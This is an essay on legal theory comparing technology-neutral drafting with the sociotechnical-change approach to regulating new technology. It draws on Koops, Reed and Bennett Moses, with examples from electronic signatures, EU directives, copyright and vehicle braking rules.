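# Technology neutrality and sociotechnical change as approaches to regulating new technology

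## Why lawmakers began to ask for technology-neutral rules

Legislators know that technology will keep changing after they pass a law about it. A rule that fits one decade's devices may miss the next decade's, or apply to people it was never meant to cover. Legal scholars have approached this problem in two ways. Some focus on wording and ask whether a rule should be technology-neutral, meaning that it neither names nor favours a particular technology, or technology-specific, meaning that it is written for a named technology or technical method. Others start from sociotechnical change, which is the change that technology and its use bring about in what people make, what they do and how they relate to one another. They think regulators should ask what new conduct and relationships a technology makes possible, and whether existing law still fits them.

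Most of the argument comes from four authors. Bert-Jaap Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated the demand for neutral regulation of information and communication technology as a policy one-liner and examined what it could mean. Chris Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, asked whether neutral rules achieve what legislators want from them. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argued for looking at the whole legal system, not only at how statutes are drafted. In separate work, Matthijs Maas has built on her approach and applied it to AI governance.

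A regulator who wants to limit radio interference can write a technology-specific rule that orders every operator to use GSM, the mobile telephone standard that Europe imposed in the 1990s. The regulator can also write a technology-neutral rule that sets a ceiling on interference and lets operators decide how to meet it. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that a regulator's choice of equipment can go out of date quickly and lock out competing solutions. They also note that a small company can easily follow an order to install a certain component, but may have to guess which component will produce a required result.

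Neutral wording does not by itself keep a rule working as intended when technology changes. In *Foreword*, the consultant Roger Clarke (2017) gives the example of the Australian Road Rules, which forbid vehicles to make "unnecessary noise". The rule mentions no type of engine, but its drafters were thinking of loud vehicles. Electric cars created a need for a minimum noise level, so that pedestrians can hear them coming. Clarke writes that a drafter would have needed "an extraordinarily broad and flexible mind" to provide for this.

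Both terms are unrelated to the claim that technology is morally neutral. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller, 2021) illustrates that claim with a knife, which one person may use for murder and another to peel an apple for someone who is starving. If the claim is right, the knife itself is neither good nor bad. A legislator could reject the claim and still prefer rules that name no technology.

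### The Audio Home Recording Act

The US Audio Home Recording Act shows what can go wrong with a technology-specific rule. Congress passed it in 1992 to compensate copyright owners when people made digital copies of recordings. At the time, people made these copies on digital tape, and Congress designed the Act for tape rather than for digital copying in general. People then began to copy music over the internet. In 1999, a federal appeals court held in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems* that a portable MP3 player fell outside the Act. Bennett Moses reports that by 2007 copyright owners received nothing under the Act for a vast amount of digital copying, most of it online.

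The Act still applied to tape, and Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal it. But Congress's purpose outlasted the conduct that the Act described. The Act was under-inclusive, meaning that it did not cover some of the conduct its purpose required it to cover. Congress would have needed another statute to pursue its original goal.

A rule can also be worded too generally. Bennett Moses gives the invented example "All must act so as to preserve human life". No invention could make this rule outdated, but a car maker could not work out from it which brakes to fit. Under such a general rule, people lose legal certainty, the ability to tell in advance what the law requires of them.

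### How neutrality became a policy, 1997 to 2002

Governments took up the idea when they began to plan for commerce on the internet. On 1 July 1997 President Clinton released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. His *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997) directed the heads of federal departments and agencies to follow the framework's principles. The framework argued that business models had to change as quickly as the technology, so government attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if the rules were technology-specific. For electronic payments, which were still experimental, it advised officials to watch developments case by case and avoid inflexible and highly prescriptive rules. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of regulation for telecommunications, radio and television would fit the internet.

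In 1997, the case for technology-neutral rules combined two claims. The first, about drafting, was that specific rules quickly become outdated. The second was that government should mostly stay out of the new market and let industry regulate itself. A legislator can accept the first and reject the second.

In the *Joint Statement From Australia and the United States on Electronic Commerce* (1998), issued in November of that year, the Clinton administration and the Australian government agreed that electronic commerce needed protection of intellectual property "on a technology-neutral basis". The section on electronic signatures is more concrete, though it does not use the word "neutral". The parties to a transaction would choose their own method of authentication, governments would ensure that the law recognised that method as far as possible, and either party could try to prove in court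 that the method and the transaction were valid. A statute that recognised only one method of signing would have denied the parties that choice.

Australia's government then committed itself to neutrality in its Electronic Transactions Bill of 1999. Bennett Moses quotes the definition from the explanatory memorandum, the document in which a government explains a bill to parliament: technology neutrality means that "the law should not discriminate between different forms of technology". The concern here was unfairness between technologies, whereas the White House had worried about rules going out of date.

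The European Union came to technology neutrality through telecommunications. Its older rules regulated telephone, cable and mobile networks separately. Kamecke and Körber (2008) explain in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications* that this became hard to defend once digitalisation allowed companies to deliver the same service over networks that the law treated differently. The old divisions also risked recreating the barriers to entry that regulators were trying to remove. Under the five principles of the 2002 framework, regulation should serve clearly defined objectives, go no further than those objectives require, improve legal certainty in a changing market, aim to be technologically neutral, and operate as close as practicable to the activity in question.

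Under recital 18 of the Framework Directive, regulation is neutral if it neither requires nor favours a particular technology. Member states could still take proportionate steps to promote certain services, such as digital television, because it uses the radio spectrum more efficiently. A neutral test could also lead to unequal treatment. According to Maxwell and Bourreau, regulators applied the same method of market analysis to every network and concluded that mobile and fixed-line services generally belonged to different markets. Mobile operators were then largely free of economic regulation at the retail level, while the incumbent fixed-line companies had heavy obligations.

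Kamecke and Körber, an economist and a lawyer, feared that neutrality was turning into "an empty formula". In their best example, the European Commission deleted "metallic" from its definition of the market for local loops, the lines that connect customers to the network, to make the definition neutral. They argue that the word had identified the old copper network, allegedly a legacy that competitors had to use, and with it the historical reason for regulating at all, rather than expressing a preference for copper. Without the word, the definition could extend to fibre lines, whether or not that reason applied to them. Kamecke and Körber want less regulation in general, which may have influenced their complaint, but their example shows that a technical term in a rule can reflect a justification as well as a bias.

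By then the phrase was common in legal writing. On 11 June 2006 Bennett Moses searched the US and Canadian law reviews in the LexisNexis database for variants of "technology" within two words of "neutral". She found 506 articles, 100 of which used the terms in a different context. Few of the remaining 406 considered the phrase's ambiguity or how a drafter might achieve neutrality. She names two that discussed these questions in some detail, one of them by Koops. Her count does not measure how many writers agreed with the idea.

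Lobbyists still use the phrase. TechNet, a US industry group, asks in its *2026 State Policy Principles* (2025) that state privacy laws be "technology neutral", immediately after asking states to avoid bans and moratoriums on specific technologies. This pairs neutral wording with government restraint, much as in 1997.

### The pacing problem and the ways of changing law

Much of the appeal of neutral drafting comes from the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than lawmakers can make or revise law. The complaint is older than the internet. Lawyers had written two treatises on the legal problems of railways by 1858, and in 1970 an Australian judge described law as "marching with medicine but in the rear and limping a little". Bennett Moses, who collects such remarks, finds an important insight in them but distrusts the image of a race, which treats law and technology as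 two things at measurable stages of progress. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. She recalls that Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

How useful technology-neutral drafting is depends heavily on who can change a rule when an invention unsettles it, and how soon. It is most useful when only a slow legislature can make the change.

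Statutes are especially slow to change. Clarke blames the "glacial pace" of law reform in Australia on parliaments too absorbed in party politics to spend time on amendments that make no news. He counts this among the reasons for neutral drafting, since a more durable statute would need fewer amendments. Bennett Moses gives an example from California, where an 1872 statute conclusively presumed a child legitimate if the mother was living with her husband and he was not impotent. Parties to paternity suits had been using blood tests as evidence since the 1930s, but California did not let such tests disprove the husband's paternity until 1980. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, because the presumption also protected marriages and children, and some legislators may have wanted to keep it.

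A legislature can instead set out an aim in a statute and leave the details to an administrative agency, a public body that can make binding rules within its field. Bennett Moses notes that an agency with technical experts can usually replace an outdated rule sooner than a legislature can, though only within the powers that the statute grants it. Maxwell and Bourreau cite the US Federal Trade Commission, whose governing statute prohibits "unfair and deceptive practices". The commission can apply those words to a new technology or business model without fear of overstepping its jurisdiction. Maxwell and Bourreau add that this freedom may tempt regulators to intervene in new markets too early, and that companies unsure whether a rule covers them may delay investing. Several of Europe's established telephone companies complained of this uncertainty when deciding whether to build fibre networks,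 although they had an obvious interest in doing so.

Courts change the law by deciding what its existing words cover. They have the most room to do so under purposive interpretation, which means reading a rule according to what its makers wanted to achieve. Ronald Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, recounts how the Dutch Supreme Court extended an old property provision to electricity. The court understood the provision as meant to protect an owner's assets. It reasoned that assets generally have some independent existence and a certain value, and that people can control, transfer and accumulate them. Electricity shares those characteristics, so the provision protected it.

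American judges similarly adapted the rules of evidence to computers, in an example that Bennett Moses describes. A party could submit a business record without calling its author as a witness only if, among other conditions, the entry was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their records and discard the original, so parties could bring only a print-out to court, usually one made for the trial. Many courts changed the rule to admit print-outs without waiting for a legislature to act.

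This kind of repair depends on judges who understand the technology. Clarke, who has taken part in about twenty cases, doubts that higher court judges usually do. In a 1980s Australian software copyright case, he found that two High Court judges treated source code as instructions for a human reader, when it is a set of symbols that another program translates into something a machine can run. He concedes that both might have reached the same result by different reasoning. His sample is small and consists of cases he knew first-hand, and he found that lower courts and tribunals understood the technical facts noticeably better.

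## Koops and Reed on what neutrality means and when it helps

Judges can adapt an outdated statute only as far as its words allow, so a legislature has to decide early how general those words should be. The usual advice is to make them technology-neutral, and Koops and Reed both examined it. Reed observed that advocates of neutrality use the term in several different senses, and he asked whether it is really "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, quotes his complaint that legislators had reached their consensus "in an almost complete absence of any clear understanding" of the term.

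### What neutrality can mean

In a book he edited with Lips, Schellekens and colleagues, Koops analysed the sentence "ICT regulation should be technology-neutral" word by word. The meaning of "regulation" alone makes a large difference. If it refers only to acts of parliament, an agency can publish a standard that names a technology without breaking the principle. If it includes such standards, almost every detailed technical rule breaks it. H. Burkert, who contributed a comment to the same book, listed technological neutrality among four "myths" about regulating the information society.

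People also want neutrality for different reasons. Reed's companion article, *The Law of Unintended Consequences* (2007), quotes the 1997 White House framework, which separated two of them. Rules were to be neutral, meaning that they should "neither require nor assume a particular technology", and forward-looking, meaning that they should not hinder future technologies. A rule can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A statute that recognised every signing method now on sale would treat today's suppliers fairly but exclude any method invented later.

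*Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* describes three aims that legislators may have. They may want to avoid stifling particular designs (the innovation objective) and to stop a law from going out of date (the sustainability objective). They may also need a technology-specific rule to compensate when a particular design threatens the substance of a human right (the compensation objective), although this aim seems to contradict the term "technology neutrality". The article illustrates the compensation objective with the EU's 2009 rule on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites the same rule as one that people often called neutral although it was "nothing of the kind".

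In the 2010 article under review, Reed used "technology indifference" for the attempt to define a rule that applies equally well whatever technology people use. He also separated neutrality from equivalence, the idea that the same legal principles should govern an activity online and offline. Legislators have to settle on a principle before they can word it neutrally, and sometimes they have to change the offline rule too. In online fraud, for example, the fraudster rarely knows the victim's state of mind. The UK Parliament dealt with this in the Fraud Act 2006 by making the offence depend only on the fraudster's intention.

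### Koops's trade-off between durability and certainty

Koops concluded that neutrality is most relevant as advice to legislators. In his view, they should make laws abstract enough about technology to last, as long as the laws still give people sufficient legal certainty. These two aims conflict because the details that make a rule easy to follow often go out of date.

Koops gave several criteria for deciding how abstract a rule should be: the goal of the regulation, the nature and turbulence of the technology, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is to interpret the rule. In *Ten dimensions of technology regulation* (2010), he associates turbulence with short innovation cycles, such as those in information technology. He thinks these short cycles have worsened a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, regulators know too little about a technology's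 effects to control it well. Once they know more, people have come to depend on it, and intervention is expensive and drastic.

Besides electronic signatures, Koops examined the constitutional right to secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices. His criteria could point in different directions for these two. Suppose a constitution protects letters and telephone calls by name. The purpose of that protection plainly extends to email, but the wording may not, and constitutions are usually hard to amend. Courts also tend to read constitutional rights more generously than criminal offences, which is another reason to word the right abstractly.

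The misuse of devices is a harder case. Cybercrime laws prohibit tools for breaking into computers, and copy-protection laws prohibit tools for getting round the digital locks on music and films. If an offence names one program, someone can write another that does the same thing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. But a very broad offence could be over-inclusive, covering more than its purpose requires, such as the tools that security researchers use to test systems. People need to know in advance whether they are committing a crime, so there is a strong case here for more concrete wording, even if the legislature has to update it.

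Koops suggested three ways to get some of both. With multi-level legislation, a statute can set an abstract requirement while a lower-level regulation specifies the technology. A drafter can also use open-ended wording. Maxwell and Bourreau describe a version in which a neutral rule lists examples of technologies that satisfy it. Finally, a legislature can mix abstract and concrete rules and evaluate them periodically.

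Someone has to do the updating these remedies require, and a parliament that has no time for amendments may have no time for evaluations either. Almada's *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* identifies delegation as the common feature of all versions of neutrality, because policymakers leave it to somebody else to decide whether and how technical details matter. It therefore matters who decides and what safeguards apply. Koops's formula does not define how much certainty is "sufficient", so two legislators could accept it and still draft very different laws.

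### Electronic signatures under three kinds of rule

Koops and Reed both used electronic signatures as an example. The best-known method is public-key cryptography. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software computes a signature from the document and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching secret key and that nobody has altered the document since. A certificate from a trusted third party, called a certification authority, links the public key to a named person.

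A legislature could write this method into law. Germany did something similar in 1997, when its Digital Signature Act mandated particular signature technologies. Businesses that wanted a valid signature knew what to buy. But other countries could mandate something else, and Reed cites the risk of incompatible national laws as an important reason for the EU's Electronic Signatures Directive of 1999. The market was also very young, and Koops later gave the regulation of electronic signatures in the mid-1990s as an example of regulators inflating expectations of a technology.

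A legislature could instead accept any method that serves the purpose of a signature. English law has always looked at what a signature proves, not how it is made. The 1999 Directive took a similar approach to simple electronic signatures, which it defined as electronic data attached to or logically associated with other data that "serve as a method of authentication". A name typed at the end of an email could qualify. Courts could not reject it merely because it was electronic, but its validity as a signature still depended on national law. A UK court would have to be convinced that the sender meant to sign the email and adopt its contents. Such a rule is likely to last, but the parties may not know whether a signature is valid until a dispute reaches court. One version of the American bill on electronic signatures, in a U.S. House of Representatives report, also denied effect to state laws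 that discriminated "in favor of or against a specific technology".

A statute can also limit the choice to one method without naming it. Suppose it accepts any signature that meets a list of functional requirements, but only public-key signatures can meet them all in practice. Its wording is neutral, yet suppliers of other methods are no better off than if it had named public-key cryptography.

The Directive's higher tier came close to this. An advanced electronic signature had to be uniquely linked to the signer, capable of identifying the signer, created by means under the signer's sole control, and linked to the document so that any later change would be detectable. If it also had a qualified certificate from a third party and was created with a secure device, it had the same legal standing as a handwritten signature. Most such signatures relied on public-key cryptography. The American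 lawyer Holly Towle reported a concern that this approach would not recognise methods without certificates, such as some based on biometrics.

Reed replied that a supplier could add a certificate to a biometric signature, and that the Directive also excluded public-key signatures without one. He is right that the Directive did not favour cryptography over biometrics. But by his own account, it favoured certified signatures over uncertified ones, however reliable. Whether the Directive was neutral depends on whether a certificate counts as part of the technology or as a way of organising its use.

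Reed's own criticism of the Directive is that its drafters assumed a certification authority would check each signer's identity itself. They made the authority liable for negligence if the certificate was wrong. In practice, employers and trade associations often wanted signatures for their staff or members, whom they already knew, so they checked the identities themselves and passed the details on. These intermediaries, called registration authorities, had no direct liability under the Directive to a person who relied on a false certificate. The certification authority might escape liability too, if a court held that it had reasonably relied on the intermediary. Someone could therefore lose money through a careless identity check and have no claim under the Directive.

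The EU replaced the Directive with its 2014 eIDAS Regulation (LexisNexis, *Electronic signatures under eIDAS*, 2016). According to the law firm Keystone Law, the new definition of an advanced signature reflects the fact that signers may not, in practice, have sole control over the data used to create it. The old requirement mentioned no technology, but it assumed that only the signer held the key.

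Later inventions may not fit the idea of a signature. Whitley (2013) argues in *On technology neutral policies for e–identity* that the legal approach to neutrality fails to address discontinuous developments such as zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. A rule that accepts any method of identifying a person is neutral between those methods, but it offers little help to someone whose method is designed to avoid identification.

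### Reed's test of European law

Reed examined the directive on signatures and three other EU directives, and judged the wording of all four to be largely technology-neutral. He argues that they still coped badly with change because their drafters had unconsciously built in a "business model", his term for any pattern in how people use a technology, whether commercial or not.

The Data Protection Directive of 1995 applied to any automatic processing of personal data, whatever technology was used. But it developed from laws of the early 1970s, when an organisation typically had one computer and only a few technical staff could use it. The Directive placed its main duties on the "controller", defined as whoever determined the purposes and means of processing. By 2007, university academics were deciding for themselves what to record about their students. On a strict reading, almost all of them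 were controllers, each with a duty to notify the authorities and answer requests for access.

The same Directive restricted the "transfer" of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the European Court of Justice held that putting data on a web page did not transfer it to people abroad who could read the page. Reed feared that a company could now keep its data in Europe and let a contractor elsewhere work on it remotely, even though the rule was meant to prevent such processing.

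Reed's example of electronic money is less convincing as a case of neutral wording. The relevant directive defined electronic money as value "stored on an electronic device" because its drafters expected people to carry it on chip cards, like cash. PayPal instead kept customers' balances in its own accounts, and it was unclear whether the definition covered them. Reed treats this as a problem with the business model, but he also describes storage on a device as the one technological element in the definition, and that element caused the uncertainty. A critic could reasonably say that the definition was technology-specific.

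The directive's drafters also deliberately barred issuers of electronic money from almost all other business. When mobile telephone companies began to let customers pay merchants from prepaid credit, the UK's financial regulator tried to treat the credit as electronic money. If it had succeeded, the companies would have had to stop providing telephone services.

The Databases Directive failed mainly because of its wording, not because of new technology. It protected people who had invested substantially in the "obtaining, verification or presentation" of a database's contents. In 2004, the European Court of Justice ruled that investment in creating data did not count, so the British Horseracing Board lost protection for a database of its own racing information. The European Commission had meant to protect such databases. Reed thinks the Board would have won if the Directive had required only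 a substantial investment in "making" the database.

These laws did poorly against their stated aims. Reed reports that database production in the EU had not risen above its earlier level, that hardly anyone used electronic signatures outside closed groups, and that only a few electronic money institutions were authorised. These outcomes do not prove that the drafting was to blame, since people may have had little need for electronic signatures, for example. Reed's argument is stronger where he traces a difficulty to particular words, such as "transfer" and "controller".

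Reed recommends that regulators write down the pattern of use they have in mind, compare it with current practice and likely changes, and then make sure the rule does not impose that pattern. The American scholar Amelia Boss had already used the term "implementation neutrality" for laws that favour no business model over another. Reed adds that legislators can favour one without noticing, especially when they reason by analogy. In 1999, for example, Australia applied its film censorship regime to internet service providers, as if they could inspect everything they carried. The providers satisfied the law by supplying customers with filtering software, which was notoriously ineffective.

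Reed also advises regulators to govern behaviour rather than the institutions that carry it out. If the Signatures Directive had made whoever verified a signer's identity liable for mistakes, it would have covered registration authorities without mentioning them.

Reed would ideally have regulators wait until patterns of use settle. The United States decided in 1996 not to regulate electronic money until it became significant, and he thinks this turned out to be wise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that a well-designed, time-tested legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology and that premature regulation may lock in early designs. Waiting is harder when there is already a conflict to resolve. The EU adopted the directives Reed studied because its member states had incompatible laws.

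Reed prefers to draft the most general rule likely to achieve its objective, and he says less than Koops about how general rules make the law less certain for people. But his model is financial regulation, where legislation sets out general principles, a supervisor explains them in rules that it can change quickly, and the industry writes detailed codes of practice. This is close to Koops's multi-level legislation. For both, neutral wording in legislation works best when more specific rules sit below it.

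### Objections from surveillance and copyright law

A neutral rule can have much greater effects when people apply it to a new technology. Suppose a statute lets police collect records of communications without a warrant, and its drafters had lists of dialled telephone numbers in mind. If the wording also covers records of the web pages a person has visited, police can learn far more under the same power, though no legislator has voted for the change. Ian Hosein and Alberto Escudero Pascual, whom Craig quotes, warned in 2002 that attempts at neutrality could "reduce democratic protections and oversight". Paul Ohm argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws in a 2010 article.

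Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) challenges a basic premise of the US Copyright Act, that the law should treat old and new technologies equally. Congress hoped equal treatment would keep the Act working as intended when technology changed, without frequent revisions. Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) agrees with much of Greenberg's analysis but replies that courts caused some of the errors by failing to apply the principle faithfully.

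Canadian cases support Linford to some extent, because judges have drawn different conclusions from the same principle. Craig distinguishes three readings. On the restrictive reading, a court applies the words of the statute to each new technical process. Justice Rothstein took this view in a 2012 dissent that would have required payment to composers when someone downloaded a video game containing their music. On the intermediate reading, the law should have similar effects on technologies that do the same job. In a case about Bell Canada, the Supreme Court considered whether streaming music samples to customers was "fair dealing", a permitted use of copyright works. It refused to count the total number of samples streamed, because this would have disadvantaged digital services.

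Craig prefers an expansive reading, under which courts adjust rights to keep serving the purposes of copyright as technology changes. She contrasts it with "technology blindness", where formally equal rules produce unequal results because the technologies differ. Her reading is probably the best reply to the critics, since it lets a court ask whether an old right still makes sense in a new setting. But it relies heavily on purposive interpretation, which may make the law harder to predict. Judges have also limited how far neutrality can go. In a 2015 case about the temporary digital copies that broadcasters make, Justice Rothstein, now writing for the majority, held that technological neutrality "cannot change the express terms of the Copyright Act". The copies counted as reproductions even if they were incidental to the broadcast.

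## Bennett Moses's case for looking at the whole legal system

If a court cannot go beyond the express terms of a statute, someone else has to change the rule. Koops and Reed both dealt with this partly by placing more specific rules beneath a general statute. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, which cites Koops, Bennett Moses focuses on the division of work between lawmakers. She argues that drafting alone cannot keep every statute fair and workable as technology changes, and that people who want neutrality should look for it in the legal system as a whole.

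### Four problems that follow a new technology

Technology limits what people can do, and law restricts them further. An invention can let people make things, do things and enter into relationships that nobody had in mind when writing the existing rules. This usually causes no legal difficulty. When it does, Bennett Moses finds the same four problems, whether the invention is the railway or in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body.

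People sometimes want special rules for conduct that a new technology makes possible. IVF led to calls for bans or limits on health and ethical grounds, while some governments required health insurers to pay for it. Lawmakers had no reason to consider either step before the treatment existed.

Uncertainty arises when new conduct does not fit existing legal categories. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple disagreed over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that embryos were neither persons nor property and decided the case by weighing the two parties' interests.

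IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous, since one woman can now supply the egg and another can carry the child. Bennett Moses uses this example to distinguish two kinds of vagueness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that "vehicle" clearly covers a car and less clearly covers roller skates. A careful drafter can settle that with a definition. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that the world can always change in a way that makes even a carefully defined word doubtful. A lawmaker in 1800 could not have been expected to define "mother" with egg donors in mind.

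A rule can also turn out to be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected people with an impairment that "limits" a major life activity, and the US Supreme Court read the present tense as excluding disabilities that might develop later. A healthy applicant whom an employer turned away over a genetic test showing a risk of future illness might therefore have no claim. In 2008, Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination.

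The last problem is obsolescence, which occurs when change removes a rule's subject, its justification or any practical means of enforcing it. Some American states wanted to let cattle roam, so farmers could claim for cattle damage only if they had put up a proper fence. Barbed wire then made it cheap to fence large areas, and laws meant to keep the range open no longer did so. Enforcement can also fail, for example when athletes obtain drugs that no test can detect.

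All four problems can occur without any invention, but Bennett Moses thinks technological change affects who is at fault. A drafter may choose a crude rule because it is easy to apply, and an invention can undermine that choice even though the drafter made no mistake. Reed's examples suggest she is a little generous to drafters. The drafters of the Electronic Signatures Directive overlooked the possibility that employers would check their own staff's identities, and that gap was apparent without any later invention.

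### The braking example

Bennett Moses, too, separates fair treatment of technologies from the hope that a statute will be future-proof, meaning that it keeps working as intended when technology changes. Fair treatment can require technology-specific wording. In an example she takes from Koops, a legislature may reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more than unsolicited emails because the costs differ. She then tests how far neutral drafting can go by writing a rule about car brakes and making it more general step by step.

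Bennett Moses starts with a rule that every vehicle must have ABS, a system that stops the wheels from locking under hard braking. A manufacturer knows exactly what to install, and an inspector can check that it is there. But the rule excludes any other braking system that stops a vehicle just as well.

The legislature could instead set a stopping distance. Every road vehicle would have to stop from speed *x* within *y* metres on a road covered by *z* millimetres of water. Makers of rival brakes could then compete, although they would have to test their cars for compliance, and the chosen figures might still favour one design. The rule would also measure safety only by how quickly a car stops. A car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit could fail the test, and a radar that gave earlier warning of hazards would not count towards compliance.

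The bouncing car would pass a collision standard. This standard requires tests to show that a car, again at a set speed and depth of water, cannot collide harmfully with a stationary object that becomes visible to the driver at distance *y*. The manufacturer now has to assess how the whole car behaves, and someone has to decide which collisions are harmful.

In 2007 Bennett Moses thought this rule would treat only science-fiction vehicles badly, such as the flying cars in *Back to the Future*. But the rule measures distance from the point at which an object becomes visible to a driver, and a driverless taxi has no driver. Leenes (2026) reports in *Regulating the new* that operators such as Waymo carry hundreds of thousands of paying passengers a week in such cars. Technology has thus overtaken an assumption in Bennett Moses's own draft, which supports her argument.

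Bennett Moses's rule "All must act so as to preserve human life" is at the top of the scale. It covers every possible vehicle but gives a car maker no guidance on brakes. People would also disagree about how to rank preserving life against other goals, such as economic efficiency.

Each step replaces a means with the purpose behind it. People can achieve a broad purpose in more ways than a narrow one, including ways nobody has invented yet, so a rule with a broader purpose covers more future technology. For the same reason, it gives manufacturers less guidance about what to build and makes a breach harder for inspectors to show.

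Bennett Moses advises drafters to aim for "the highest level goal at which the law is operationally effective". That level depends on the subject. Competition law can be very general, because a limit on market power makes sense whatever a company sells. But she concludes that the US Radio Act of 1927 could not have been both neutral and workable, because the only way to prevent interference at the time was to put stations on separate frequencies. She also warns against words that only happen to match what the drafter means. A drafter who writes "document" may mean any preserved communication, and can say so in a definition with a few examples.

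This is close to Koops's balance between durability and certainty, and "operationally effective" is no more exact than his "sufficient" certainty. But unlike Koops, she concludes that only a system of laws as a whole can achieve neutrality, since no level of generality suits every rule and every invention. On this view, a legal system could contain the ABS rule and still treat new brakes fairly if some institution could change the rule soon after a better brake appeared.

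### What she asks of agencies, courts and law reform bodies

In the braking example, Bennett Moses would have the legislature authorise an agency to make regulations for the safe design of vehicles. The agency would set the stopping distances and revise them when necessary. Its power would still be limited to "vehicles", so it could not regulate teleporters. She accepts that critics may call such a broad delegation illegitimate, and in 2007 she saw a small risk that an American court would find one unconstitutional.

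She also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 US Supreme Court case. Under this doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. When it was unclear whether a statute covered a new device, the agency could usually settle the question faster than the courts. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

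The decision weakens her remedy for uncertainty in US federal law. An agency can still publish its interpretation, but a company that disagrees has a better chance of defeating it in court, so people may wait longer to learn how the law applies to them. Her argument for express delegation still holds, because an agency that Congress has empowered to set vehicle standards can still replace an outdated one without a new statute. Courts will decide the limits of that power, a question new technologies often raise. She thought that even under *Chevron*, agencies had little power to resolve doubts about their own jurisdiction or conflicts over a technology that several agencies regulated.

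After *Loper Bright*, her approach depends more heavily on American judges. She wants them to interpret rules purposively, because this brings them closer to what a rule's makers would have decided if they had foreseen the invention. Judges have the most freedom with the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, gives an example from 1955, when an English court had to decide when and where a contract accepted by telex was made. Under earlier cases, an acceptance by telephone took effect when and where the other party received it, while a different rule applied to letters. Telex was instantaneous like a telephone call but written like a letter. A parliament could have left the question alone, but the court had to answer it and applied the telephone rule, though she thinks there was a good argument for the letter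 rule.

Bennett Moses does not want judges to go much further. In 1982 the American scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that courts should be able, in effect, to repeal outdated statutes. She replies that this would solve only a small part of the problem. Repealing a statute about conduct that has died out achieves little, and courts are poorly equipped to judge whether a law has become too expensive to enforce. Statutes rarely lose their justification, and when one does, judges can deal with it only if the statute's goal is clear.

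Agencies and courts mostly work with rules that already exist, so someone also has to notice when an invention calls for a new one. Bennett Moses gives this task to law reform organisations and scholars, and offers them a procedure with seven steps:

1. List the new things, activities and relationships that the technology makes possible, and any old ones that it has replaced.
2. Ask whether any of them should be banned or restricted.
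3. List the legal rules in force and, as far as possible, the purposes of each.
4. Ask whether any rule achieved its purpose partly because an old thing existed, or because a new one did not.
5. Check whether each rule applies to each new thing, and note any uncertainty.
6. If a rule does not apply, ask whether its purposes suggest that it should.
7. If a rule does apply, ask whether its purposes support this.

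Applied to genetic testing, the procedure would have exposed the gap in the disability statute. The tests produced new information about healthy people's future illnesses (step 1). It was doubtful whether the statute covered discrimination based on that information (step 5), but its purpose of preventing unfair treatment at work suggested that it should (step 6).

Bennett Moses admits that a rigorous version of the procedure "might take a professional life-time", and relies on experience to narrow the list of rules. People will also disagree about which of a rule's purposes matters most. The procedure is still useful against lawmakers who use an invention as an excuse to change a rule they already disliked, because it requires them to identify what the invention has altered. Oddly, step 2 covers only bans and restrictions, although she recognises that governments may want to encourage a new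 technology.

### From "technological" to "sociotechnical" change

In 2007 Bennett Moses defined "technological change" narrowly, as a change in what is practically possible. She left out changes in customs and in what people want to do, because she thought these were rarely sudden enough to make anyone doubt that the law could keep pace.

Bennett Moses had already complained in her 2003 article that people who say law cannot "keep up" with technology seldom explain what keeping up would mean. She suggested measuring how quickly lawmakers clarify or amend the rules that new conduct has unsettled. This gives "keeping up" a definite meaning, but only for particular rules. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), she added that the image of law racing technology overstates the problem. A Massachusetts court, for example, readily accepted a name typed at the end of an email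 as a signature because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. She agrees with *Law Proofing the Future* that old rules usually cope, but she wants someone to check whether they do.

Her 2013 article, *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology*, criticised treating technology as a "regulatory target". In a 2016 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*, she proposed replacing talk of "regulating technology" with talk of adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change. Leenes quotes her description of what changes: the things people create, the activities that are "possible and performed", and the networks of people and technology that form around them.

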